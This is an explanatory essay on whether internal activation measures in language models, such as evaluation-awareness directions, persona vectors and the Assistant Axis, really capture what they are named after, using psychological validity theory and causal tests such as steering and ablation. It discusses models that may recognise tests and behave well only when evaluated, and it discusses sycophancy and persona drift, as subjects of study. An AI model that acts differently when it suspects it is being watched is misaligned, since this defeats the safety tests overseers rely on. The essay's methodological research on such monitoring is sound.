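# Construct validity of internal-state measures in language models: correlation with behaviour and causal intervention as tests

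## What is measured inside a language model, and how

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists step by step, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record the numbers along the way. Researchers have turned such recordings into measures and given them psychological names, such as sentiment, risk-taking, desperation, evaluation awareness, and distance from the model's usual helpful persona. Naming a measure does not establish that it captures what the name describes.

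One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability might behave well only in safety tests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a score for it from the internal state of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and applied the score to four collections of prompts that test models for deception. The score classed 100% of the prompts in one collection, about insider trading, as test-like, and 94%, 81% and 37% of those in the other three. The team concluded that models may readily identify current deception tests as artificial.

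The score may not measure whether the model recognises a test. The model made no statement about tests here. When the team looked at individual prompts, those on the test side often had more structure or formatting, and some real user requests landed there because they resembled benchmark maths questions. A model that recognised tests would produce this pattern, but a model that only registered layout might produce it too. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after, when nobody can observe that thing directly. Here, the evidence would have to justify inferring "the model recognises a test" from "these prompts score like the test examples".

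### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next in the standard design, the transformer. The model replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to each vector. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds it in. A feed-forward block computes something from the updated vector and adds that too. For one token at layer l:

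x_mid = x_(l−1) + attention(x_(l−1) of this token and all earlier ones)

x_l = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer 20 is the original table entry plus the contributions of all twenty layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, and whatever one layer writes into it stays there until a later layer cancels it. Here, an activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer for one token.

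Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A 500-token prompt therefore produces 16,000 vectors, or about 65 million numbers. A measure of evaluation awareness reduces these to a single number.

Researchers usually measure a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the coordinates, and seldom a single coordinate. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could in theory rotate the whole residual stream, rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate should have a particular meaning. In practice, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates do stand out, and tentatively attributed this to the training algorithm. In an early study of directions, *Linear Representations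 of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), several fitting methods run on toy film reviews found nearly the same direction for positive against negative sentiment.

### The difference of means

The simplest way to get a direction needs two piles of text, one that shows the trait and one that does not. Run the model on both, average the activations in each pile, and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋,  v = d / ‖d‖

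Here μ₊ is the average for the trait texts, μ₋ the average for the contrast texts, and ‖d‖ the length of d. Dividing by it leaves a unit vector v that records only which way the two averages differ. The score of a new activation h is its projection onto that direction, the sum of the products of matching coordinates:

s = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and average (4, 1) for the trait texts and (1, 1) for the contrast texts. The difference is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives the unit direction (1, 0). A new text with activation (2.5, 7) scores 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 7 = 2.5, halfway between the contrast average, which scores 1, and the trait average, which scores 4. A researcher might report that the model shows the trait to a moderate degree.

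The score leaves out the 7. When both coordinates are counted, the new activation is about 6.2 units from each of the two averages, twice as far as they are from each other. It resembles neither group, so the measure may not apply to this text. The score doesn't show this, because (2.5, 7), (2.5, 1) and (2.5, −40) all score 2.5. In a real model, the score reduces an activation of 4,096 or more numbers to one.

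The unit of the score is also arbitrary. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) rescales the line through the two averages so that the contrast average is at −1 and the trait average at +1, which puts the toy activation at 0. Without this kind of rescaling, scores from different models are not comparable. For example, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance per coordinate within a class of texts was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

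The "Assistant Axis" is a measure built this way at scale. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, from editor to ghost, under five different instructions per character. A second model judged whether each answer was in character. The team averaged the activations over the answers that passed for each character, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model in its default persona. They project activations onto the resulting direction to measure how far a model has drifted from that persona. They also extracted the main directions along which the characters differ, the first of which is close to the axis. Together, these directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance of activations in ordinary chat responses. They think the rest likely reflects the content and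 syntax of what the model is writing.

A single direction may also be too few to represent a concept. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) accept that one direction often suffices for a yes-or-no concept such as refusal. For concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, they found that regions with several dimensions and their own offset from zero steered models more reliably than single directions did. The name "evaluation awareness" does not show whether the concept is more like refusal or more like "animals".

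### Trained probes and AUROC

A linear probe also ends in a weighted sum, but a fitting procedure picks the weights. The commonest kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that an activation h belongs to the trait class as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p matches the labels as well as it can. The language model itself stays fixed. Since a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples, its accuracy counts only on examples that it did not see in fitting. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) takes this a step further. Its probe has to tell which of nine sentences the experimenters injected into the model's activations, and the testing procedure keeps all trials that share a passage together, so that the probe cannot score by recognising the passage.

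A probe and a difference of means measure slightly different things. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's weights a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Papers mix up the terms. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, call their instrument a linear probe although it is a difference of means. Many other methods exist, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists nine, among them medians, support vector machines and principal components, plus a random direction as a control.

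Most papers judge these scores against labels by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three test prompts score 4, 3 and 2 and two ordinary prompts score 2.5 and 1, the test prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. On a public set of prompts labelled as testing or deployment, the direction of Nguyen and colleagues reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction.

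AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off or common unit, but it doesn't show why the two groups differ. A score that tracked the number of bullet points would have a high AUROC on any data set whose tests had more of them. A claim like "100% of insider-trading prompts are test-like" does need a cut-off. The team chose the cut-off that best separated the two classes in the public set and applied it unchanged to the deception prompts. If those prompts differ from the public set in some way that shifts every score, the percentage shifts too.

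### Geometric measures

The third kind of instrument compares activations with each other and needs no direction for the trait at all. Euclidean distance, ‖h₁ − h₂‖, is one option. Cosine similarity is more common:

cos(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones, and ignores length.

With many items, one can compute the cosine for every pair and arrange the values in a similarity matrix. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this for 5,000 nouns in eight models. They built a second matrix from behaviour, by asking each model which words go together, and correlated the two matrices over half a million word pairs. This procedure, called representational similarity analysis, can compare a table of word choices with lists of 4,096 numbers, though the two have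 no coordinates in common, because it uses only the similarities between items within each.

Activations in transformers tend to lie in a narrow cone, so the cosine between any two of them is high. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtract the overall average from every vector before computing cosines. This can change the result greatly, even though the model stays the same. In the toy example, (4, 1) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.86. Subtracting their midpoint, (2.5, 1), gives (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which have a cosine of −1.

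### Two interventions

So far the researcher only reads. Someone who has a direction can also write to the stream while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple a of the unit direction v, and ablation removes whatever component the activation has along it:

steering: h → h + a v

ablation: h → h − (v · h) v

In the toy example, steering (2.5, 7) with a = 1.5 gives (4, 7), which scores like a typical trait text but still has the same unusual second coordinate. Ablation gives (0, 7), whose score of 0 is below the contrast average of 1, so removing a direction is not the same as making the activation look like that of a text without the trait.

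Papers set the strength of steering differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, scale v to the average length of activations at the steered layer, while Sadeghi and Becker scale it to the length of the individual activation they change. Ablation requires no choice of strength, and its result is the same whether v points towards the trait or away from it. But a later layer can restore the component along v. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), a study of a sentiment direction, follows the common protocol of removing the component at every layer and token. It repeats the ablation with three random directions for comparison.

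### What each instrument leaves open

None of these formulas specifies which texts to contrast, which layer and token to read, or how to combine tokens. Two groups can therefore use the same formula and give the result the same name, but end up with different measures.

The first step is to choose the contrast texts. In one example pair from Nguyen and colleagues, both texts contain the same multiple-choice question about whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, but one ends with the letter for yes and the other with the letter for no. Heidari and colleagues use sixteen pairs, in which each text opens with a statement that the model is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Both groups call the resulting direction evaluation awareness. But the first pair differs in the answer given about the model's own situation, while the sixteen pairs differ in what the model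 is told, and it is not obvious that these contrasts should yield the same direction.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to measure. With six training sets and 80 layers, Nguyen and colleagues had 480 candidate directions, and they picked the best layer for each set by its AUROC on the same public prompts on which they report 0.816. This makes the figure look somewhat better than it should against the random control, whose layer was not selected in this way. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies Nguyen and colleagues' texts and scoring procedure to other models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the best layer for trained probes was at a median depth of 46% across 35 models. Sadeghi and Becker used a cleaner method, fixing a depth of about 44% in advance and checking afterwards that other layers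 would have done hardly any better.

Whether a probe detects anything can depend on the token position where activations are read. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses probes to predict from a model's activations whether it will emit a particular marker. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 just before the model began to reason and 0.609 at the first step of the reasoning. Later in the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the four benchmarks, but on another, one probe reached 0.86 at a late position.

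Pooling, the way of combining tokens, is the easiest choice to overlook. Nguyen and colleagues average the score over every token of the prompt. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from answer tokens alone but combines tokens differently when it scores. It cautions that the sign of the score then no longer reliably means "more like a test" or "more like deployment". Heidari and colleagues found a starker effect of pooling in Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model. At the last token, their direction separated tests from ordinary prompts in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but was near chance in all later layers. When they averaged over all tokens instead, the middle layers separated the two as well.

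## What would make such a measurement valid

When two research groups give different directions the same name, they need a way to decide whether the name fits either one. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. Under their main theories of validity, a correlation between a score and some outcome is not enough to make a measure valid, but the theories differ on what else it needs.

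### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the classic statement of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to defend that interpretation, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Using X only to predict sweating doesn't require an interpretation.

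They then add that X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with loss of intellectual efficiency under painful shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class, vocational aims or values. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition, and the near-zero correlations support that interpretation as much as the high ones do.

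A pattern of results counts as evidence only if a theory predicts it. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory a nomological network, meaning a system of exact or statistical laws that connect constructs with each other and with observable things. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. At least some of the laws must involve observations, since otherwise no result could count against the theory.

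A rough network for evaluation awareness might contain four predictions. The score should rise when a model has good reason to think it is in a test. It should be higher when the model remarks in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. It should predict where the model's behaviour in tests differs from its ordinary behaviour. And it should not depend on prompt length when the signs of a test are the same. The AUROC that Nguyen and colleagues reported is evidence only about the first prediction.

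A correlation stronger than the network predicts can also count against a measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that children's scores on an intelligence item should rise with age, but that an item correlating 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect. Similarly, a score that perfectly separated test prompts from ordinary prompts would be a doubtful measure of evaluation awareness, unless models really do recognise every test. The score would more probably reflect where the prompts came from.

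The same paper shows how to put limits on the share of a score that the construct explains. Suppose that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the theory defines as independent of creativity. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit for the share that creativity explains, which therefore lies between 36% and 84%. One could do the same calculation for an activation score and prompt length, provided that the theory makes length irrelevant.

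An internal measure could first be judged against behaviour and later become more trustworthy than behaviour. People first judged thermometers, for example, by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch, a theory of heat explained them, and people came to trust thermometers over touch. That trust rested on lawful relations between the readings and many other quantities, such as melting points and gas pressure, and activation scores have few such relations so far.

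All this assumes that researchers accept the same network. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one researcher counts repressed hostility as aggression and another counts only open assault, the same evidence will convince the first that a test measures aggression and the second that it does not. Nguyen and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues may disagree in this way, since they built their directions from different kinds of contrast.

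### Validity as a judgement about an interpretation

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the older kinds of validity into one concept. He defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. The judgement applies to the interpretation, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

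He distinguishes six aspects of this judgement, all of which have a counterpart for activation measures:

- **Content:** whether the contrast texts cover the whole construct.
- **Substantive:** whether the process that produces the scores is the one the theory describes.
- **Structural:** whether the parts of the score relate to each other as the theory expects.
- **Generalisability:** whether the interpretation holds for other models and settings.
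- **External:** how the score relates to behaviour and to other measures.
- **Consequential:** what happens when people act on the score, for example when a laboratory releases a model because its evaluation-awareness score is low.

No one kind of evidence is compulsory. If a study of behaviour is impossible, the other evidence has to carry more weight.

Messick also names two ways a measure can fail. It underrepresents its construct if it is too narrow, as a direction built only from multiple-choice questions might be. It contains construct-irrelevant variance if something other than the construct also affects it, as when difficult wording in a history test lowers the scores of poor readers. He warns that people can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of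 the broader "mathematical power" described in American teaching standards.

A model may well recognise a test by the layout of the prompt, as a student recognises an exam paper. If so, its score on a measure of evaluation awareness should vary with layout, because layout is the model's evidence that it is being tested. Layout contaminates the score only when it raises the score without the model recognising a test. A correlation with formatting therefore doesn't refute the measure, and a correction that removes everything related to formatting may remove part of the construct.

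### Validity as causation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much shorter definition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and doesn't depend on what anyone has found out about it. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, therefore distinguishes validity from validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. An interpretation can have good support and still be false. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) gives the example of eighteenth-century measurements of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning materials gave off.

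Borsboom argues against defining validity by correlation. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but someone who records the thunder is not measuring the lightning. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, yet bathroom scales do not measure height. Correlations also depend on the population. If a set of rods are all equally long, an accurate ruler's readings have no correlation with length, though each reading is correct.

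He thinks the nomological network fails for a different reason, which is that psychological theories are too loose to single out one attribute. "Whatever rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour" describes intelligence, but also many other things. The four predictions about evaluation awareness above have the same weakness, because a general tendency to treat a prompt as formal or artificial might satisfy all of them.

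The causal definition concerns only differences. Borsboom claims that differences in intelligence produce differences in scores, not that one person's intelligence produces that person's score. Researchers making a claim about a language model should therefore specify which differences they mean. Differences in test recognition between prompts might cause differences in a single model's scores, without those scores showing which of two models recognises tests more often.

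This definition also allows a valid test to be useless. Newton's *The importance of ideas* describes a test as valid in this sense as soon as some signal from the attribute gets through, however much noise and interference come with it. An evaluation-awareness score would be valid, for example, even if recognition accounted for only a small part of its variation and vocabulary for the rest. To use the score in practice, one also has to know how large each part is, which Cronbach and Meehl try to establish with their limits.

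Some scores need no validation because they do not detect anything. Borsboom calls socioeconomic status an index because it is defined as a weighted sum of things like salary, education and neighbourhood. A projection onto Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is also an index if it is used only to describe how far an activation lies from the default average along that axis. It needs validation when someone takes it as a sign that the model is abandoning its persona.

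The theories disagree about a simple case. Suppose that benchmark-style prompts raise an activation score and separately make the model more careful, without the model recognising that it is being tested. Many of the correlations predicted for a measure of evaluation awareness would still appear. Cronbach and Meehl would let researchers interpret the score as evaluation awareness until a prediction failed. Messick would want evidence about the process that produces the score and would ask what the score is for. Borsboom and colleagues would consider the measure invalid from the start and the correlations misleading.

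A definition of validity that requires the state to cause the score is hard to apply to people, but it is easier to test in language models because a researcher can run the identical model on two versions of a prompt or overwrite an activation partway through a run. However, unlike a thermometer, which is separate from the water it measures, an activation score is calculated from the same activity that would presumably make up the model's state. If a model's recognition that it is being tested simply were the component of its activations along the measured direction, that recognition would not cause the score in the ordinary sense. The causal condition makes most sense when researchers can also identify the state separately from the score, for example through activity in earlier layers or effects on many kinds of output.

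### Two causal claims

Papers on internal measures tend to make two causal claims together: that the state causes the reading, and that the state causes the behaviour. A toy model helps to separate them. Let C be the construct, F a surface property such as layout, s the score and y the behaviour:

s = aC + bF + u

y = cC + dF + ks + w

The letters u and w stand for everything else, and C, F, u and w are unrelated to one another. The claim about the reading is that a is not zero. The claim about behaviour is that c + ak is not zero, where c is the effect that bypasses the direction and ak the effect that runs through it. The covariance of score and behaviour, which is their correlation before rescaling, is then

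Cov(s, y) = ac·Var(C) + bd·Var(F) + k·Var(s)

In this example, every variable has variance 1. If a = 0.8, c = 0.5 and the other coefficients are zero, the construct drives both score and behaviour, and they correlate at 0.40. If instead b = 0.8, d = 0.5 and the other coefficients are zero, layout drives both and the construct has no effect, but the correlation is still 0.40. A correlation between score and behaviour therefore establishes neither claim.

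Steering changes s directly, so the resulting change in y gives an estimate of k. But k can be large when a is zero. The direction then affects behaviour, but the score's natural variation comes from layout or something else. k can also be zero when a and c are large. The score then tracks the state well, but the state affects behaviour through other parts of the model, and changing the score has no effect. So neither successful nor failed steering settles whether a measure is valid. Showing that the state affects behaviour through the direction requires evidence for both a and k.

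Estimating a is the hard part, because it requires changing the state while leaving the surface alone, and nobody can set the state directly. Cronbach and Meehl describe how psychologists handle this when checking a supposed measure of personal involvement in a task. The psychologists give instructions meant to create involvement in some tasks and not in others, and see whether the measure detects the difference. The equivalent for a model would be to give it reasons to believe that it is in a test, but the score may respond to the wording of those reasons. It helps to use several kinds of reason that share little vocabulary or format, because a single surface explanation would then have to account for the score's response to all of them.

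The following table shows how the usual tests bear on the two claims.

| Result | The state causes the reading | The state causes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Score correlates with behaviour | Possible, not shown | Possible, not shown |
| Correlation persists among prompts with the same surface | More plausible, as some rivals drop out | More plausible, as some rivals drop out |
| Score rises when researchers induce the state in several unlike ways | Direct support, if the inductions work | No support unless behaviour changes too |
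| Steering along the direction changes behaviour | No support | Supports one link, from direction to behaviour |
| Ablating the direction changes behaviour | No support | Supports one link, from direction to behaviour |
| Separately built measures of the state agree | Some support, if they share no surface cues | No support |

Agreement between measures of the same trait is most informative when there is also evidence that measures of different traits disagree. Psychologists check both with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between measures of several traits, each measured by several methods.

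### Criteria for representation and belief

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a component of a language model represents a property. First, the component's activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can show. Second, the model must use that information, which takes an intervention to show. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, meaning that the component can represent the wrong value and the model then acts on the mistake.

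The last condition separates a representation from a mere trace, such as smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it. The condition also helps interpret the real user requests that scored as test-like in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, because the scores alone cannot show whether the model or the measure was mistaken. If the model also treated those requests as tests, for instance by behaving as it does in known tests, the high scores would suggest that the model was mistaken and would count in favour of the measure. If it treated them like any other request, the mistake would more likely lie in the measure.

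*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for belief representations. Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence means that its values fit together logically, so that a model that gives a high value to a statement gives a low one to its denial. Some truth probes fail this condition. Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic. Use, which Harding also requires, means that the model's output depends on the representation.

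Evaluation awareness looks like a belief, since its content is "this is a test", so a claim that a model has it should be tested against all four conditions. An AUROC on labelled prompts addresses accuracy, but only if the labels mark situations that the model could reasonably be expected to tell apart. Coherence would require the score for "this is a test" to rise as the score for "this is a real user" falls on the same prompt, and vice versa. Uniformity would require one direction to work for chat, coding and agent tasks. Risk-taking is a disposition with no true or false content, so accuracy and coherence have no obvious meaning for it, and a network of predicted choices fits better.

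### From the signal back to the state

Brain imaging researchers faced a similar problem earlier. They would see activity in a region that previous studies had linked with, say, fear, and conclude that their subjects felt fear. Poldrack (2006), in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*, called this reverse inference and analysed it with Bayes' rule. The previous studies show how often the region is active when people feel fear. Inferring fear from the activity requires the probability of fear given that activity, which also depends on how often the region is active when people don't feel fear.

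Say that a signal appears in 80% of cases with the state and in 40% of cases without it. Before looking, the state is as likely as not. Then

P(state | signal) = (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.67

The signal is twice as common with the state as without it, so observing it raises the probability of the state from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to 18%. A more selective signal, which appears in only 5% of cases without the state, raises the probability from 50% to 94%, or from 10% to 64%.

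For activation measures, the difficult figure to estimate is the false positive rate, which is how often the measure gives a high score when the state is absent. Studies of evaluation awareness usually estimate it from the ordinary prompts in their own data sets. But long legal documents, school homework, customer forms and other text might also raise the score when the model has not recognised a test. If the data set contains few of these, the true rate could be 40% when the study reports 5%. The starting odds also vary, since they are even in a data set with equal numbers of test and deployment prompts but not in real user traffic.

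### Scores used only to predict

Some users of internal measures can leave most of these questions aside. A company that wants to flag conversations likely to end in a harmful answer needs a score that ranks them well by that risk, and the score's name does not matter. Cronbach and Meehl accept this kind of use without reservation. An employer need not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks if the block test predicts something the employer does care about. The company's criterion is the behaviour itself, so the score needs predictive validity, which means accuracy on new cases, with a cut-off fixed beforehand and a tolerable number of false alarms.

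This position is probably right for many monitors, but it covers only the conditions in which someone has checked the prediction. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where nobody knows how the test correlates with the outcome, and has to rely on general knowledge about anxiety. A safety team faces the same problem when it applies a monitor to a new model or a new kind of task. Without a supported construct behind the score, the team has to collect new evidence each time.

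The position also does not justify the psychological name. If a score predicts harmful answers and its makers call it "desperation", readers will infer when it should rise and what would lower it, but predictive accuracy does not support those inferences.

### Carrying the theory over to language models

Several recent works apply validity theory to language models, mostly to benchmarks and questionnaires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three theories and prefers the nomological one. He thinks that Messick's approach offers too little help in working out what a construct is, and that the causal approach demands too much because it requires showing that a capability such as reasoning exists inside the model. Research on model internals has so far mainly found narrower things, such as a mechanism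 for addition or a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. He adds that rich nomological networks are easier to build for models than for people, because researchers can give the same model any number of further tests.

His argument is weaker for activation measures than for benchmarks. Researchers can report a benchmark score as a pattern of behaviour without claiming anything about the model's internals, but if they call a score read from the residual stream evaluation awareness, they have already made such a claim and can't easily avoid the causal question. Nomological predictions are still the best way to decide what the state would have to do.

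*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists, combines the study of what scores mean with the study of cause and effect, and requires more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model to classify other people's texts needs to show accuracy and reliability. Claims about the model's own traits also need evidence of construct validity, and claims that the model works like a human mind need the most evidence. Lin's companion article, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), sets out the requirements for each level and requires interventions such as ablation only when researchers treat the language model as a model of human cognition. That seems too lenient for internal measures, because the claim that a direction carries evaluation awareness is a claim about mechanism even when the research isn't about human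 minds.

Lin's main objection is that the constructs may not apply to language models. A model can endorse the sentence "I worry about the future", but anxiety in humans presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and research has not established that current models have these. Good statistics on a questionnaire would not show what, if anything, the answers refer to. Lin also reports that models have agreed both that they are introverts and that they are extroverts, which suggests that the items do not relate to one another as they do in people's answers. The objection shows that validating a test on humans does not make it valid for models, but it leaves open whether models have anything resembling anxiety.

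Lin recommends "computational analogs", constructs that keep the theoretical role of the human original and drop what depends on human biology or experience. For desperation, one might specify a state that builds up as attempts fail and options run out, subsides when a new option appears, and makes a model more willing to break rules. Each part can be tested without taking a view on what the model feels. Freiesleben would start closer to the human theory, reasoning that readers will understand the word in its human sense anyway, and revise its network of relationships where models depart from it. The two strategies differ less in practice than in what they let people conclude at the start. Desperation, which has a long history as a human concept, needs such a strategy more than evaluation awareness, which, as researchers use the term, was about models from the beginning.

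Methods developed for humans can mislead even when the construct is suitable. Psychologists often use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to benchmark results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to represent model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, and human populations have no equivalent. Kearns predicted results on unseen benchmarks better with a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. Comparing internal measures across models can create the same problem. If an evaluation-awareness score and a behaviour both increase with size, they will correlate across models even if the score has nothing to do with recognising tests.

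## Correlation between internal measures and behaviour

If an internal score measures sycophancy, the model should flatter users more when the score is high. A researcher can check this by recording the score in many situations and correlating it with the model's behaviour in each, which is called the behavioural criterion. A correlation does not establish that the state causes the score or the behaviour, but if a measure fails to predict behaviour it should predict, its validity is doubtful. Some versions of the test exclude more rival explanations than others.

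### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) start with a short description of a trait. A language model uses this to write pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's first message), questions likely to bring out the trait, and a grading rubric. The persona vector is the mean activation from replies that show the trait minus the mean from replies that do not. The team did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

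One test of trait vectors as monitors used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply, was projected onto the trait's vector. A second model then graded the replies for the trait on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlations between projections and grades ranged from 0.75 to 0.83.

These correlations came mainly from differences between types of prompt, such as encouraging and discouraging ones. They were weaker among prompts of the same type. The team concluded that the vectors detect explicit shifts well but may be less reliable for subtle changes in ordinary use.

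They also fine-tuned (further trained) the models on data that brought out the traits to different degrees. The shift of a model's activations along a trait's persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait. Shifts along the vectors for other traits correlated with it at 0.34 to 0.86. The upper end of that range suggests that part of the signal is general and would appear for any undesirable trait.

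In the steering experiments, adding a trait's vector during generation raised the grade for that trait, and subtracting it lowered the grade, though strong subtraction also hurt performance on a test of general knowledge. The team also steered models towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, to reduce how much the training data pushed them that way, and the models picked up less of the trait. These results support a link from direction to behaviour, but they do not explain why the correlation weakens within a type of prompt.

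### When one prompt raises both

A small invented example shows how a strong correlation can arise in this way. A model answers three questions under a system prompt that tells it to be careful, and three under one that tells it to be ruthless. Each answer has an internal score and a grade for bad behaviour:

| System prompt | (score, behaviour) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | (1, 10), (2, 12), (3, 10) | 0 |
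| Ruthless | (8, 80), (9, 82), (10, 80) | 0 |
| All six pairs | | 0.97 |

Under either prompt alone, the score doesn't help to predict the grade, but in the pooled data it seems to predict it almost perfectly. The correlation depends on multiplying each score's distance from the average score by the matching grade's distance from the average grade, then adding up the results for all six pairs. Here the sum is 735. Each prompt's average score is 3.5 from the overall average, and its average grade is 35 from the overall average in the same direction, so the difference between prompts contributes 6 × 3.5 × 35 = 735, the whole sum.

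The system prompt may be a common cause of the score and the behaviour, as layout was in the earlier toy model. The score might respond to violent vocabulary in the prompt while the behaviour follows from the instruction. But the same six pairs would appear if the ruthless prompt put the model into a ruthless state that produced the behaviour and that the score detected. The pooled correlation is also based on only two independent observations, since the three questions under each prompt add almost no information.

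Correlating a measure with behaviour across responses to the same prompt rules out differences between prompts as an explanation for the correlation. But if the state hardly varies under one prompt, even a valid measure will show little correlation, as in Borsboom's example of a ruler used on rods of equal length. A zero correlation within prompts therefore weakens the case for a measure without refuting it.

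A score read at the last prompt token is the same for every reply the model samples from that prompt, so researchers cannot correlate it with differences in behaviour between those replies. They instead compare different questions under the same instruction, but differences between the questions may then affect both the score and the behaviour. A score averaged over the reply varies between samples, but it may reflect the behaviour in words the model has already written.

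Four design choices help with these problems:

| Design | Explanation it helps to exclude | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on new prompts | The score fits only the wording or topics of the data that produced it | New prompts may share cues with the old ones |
| Correlating within a prompt or type of prompt | Differences between prompts raise score and behaviour separately | Questions still differ, and the state may vary too little |
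| Reading the score before the reply | The score reflects words the model has already written | The prompt can still cause both |
| Comparing with a prediction from the text alone | The score repeats what a reader of the prompt could tell | A poor text predictor makes the score look better |

### The Assistant Axis and persona drift

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to track models over the course of conversations. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with another language model playing the user, and repeated this with three different models as the user. During coding and writing help, the models' projection onto the axis stayed in the range of the default persona. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, which the team calls persona drift.

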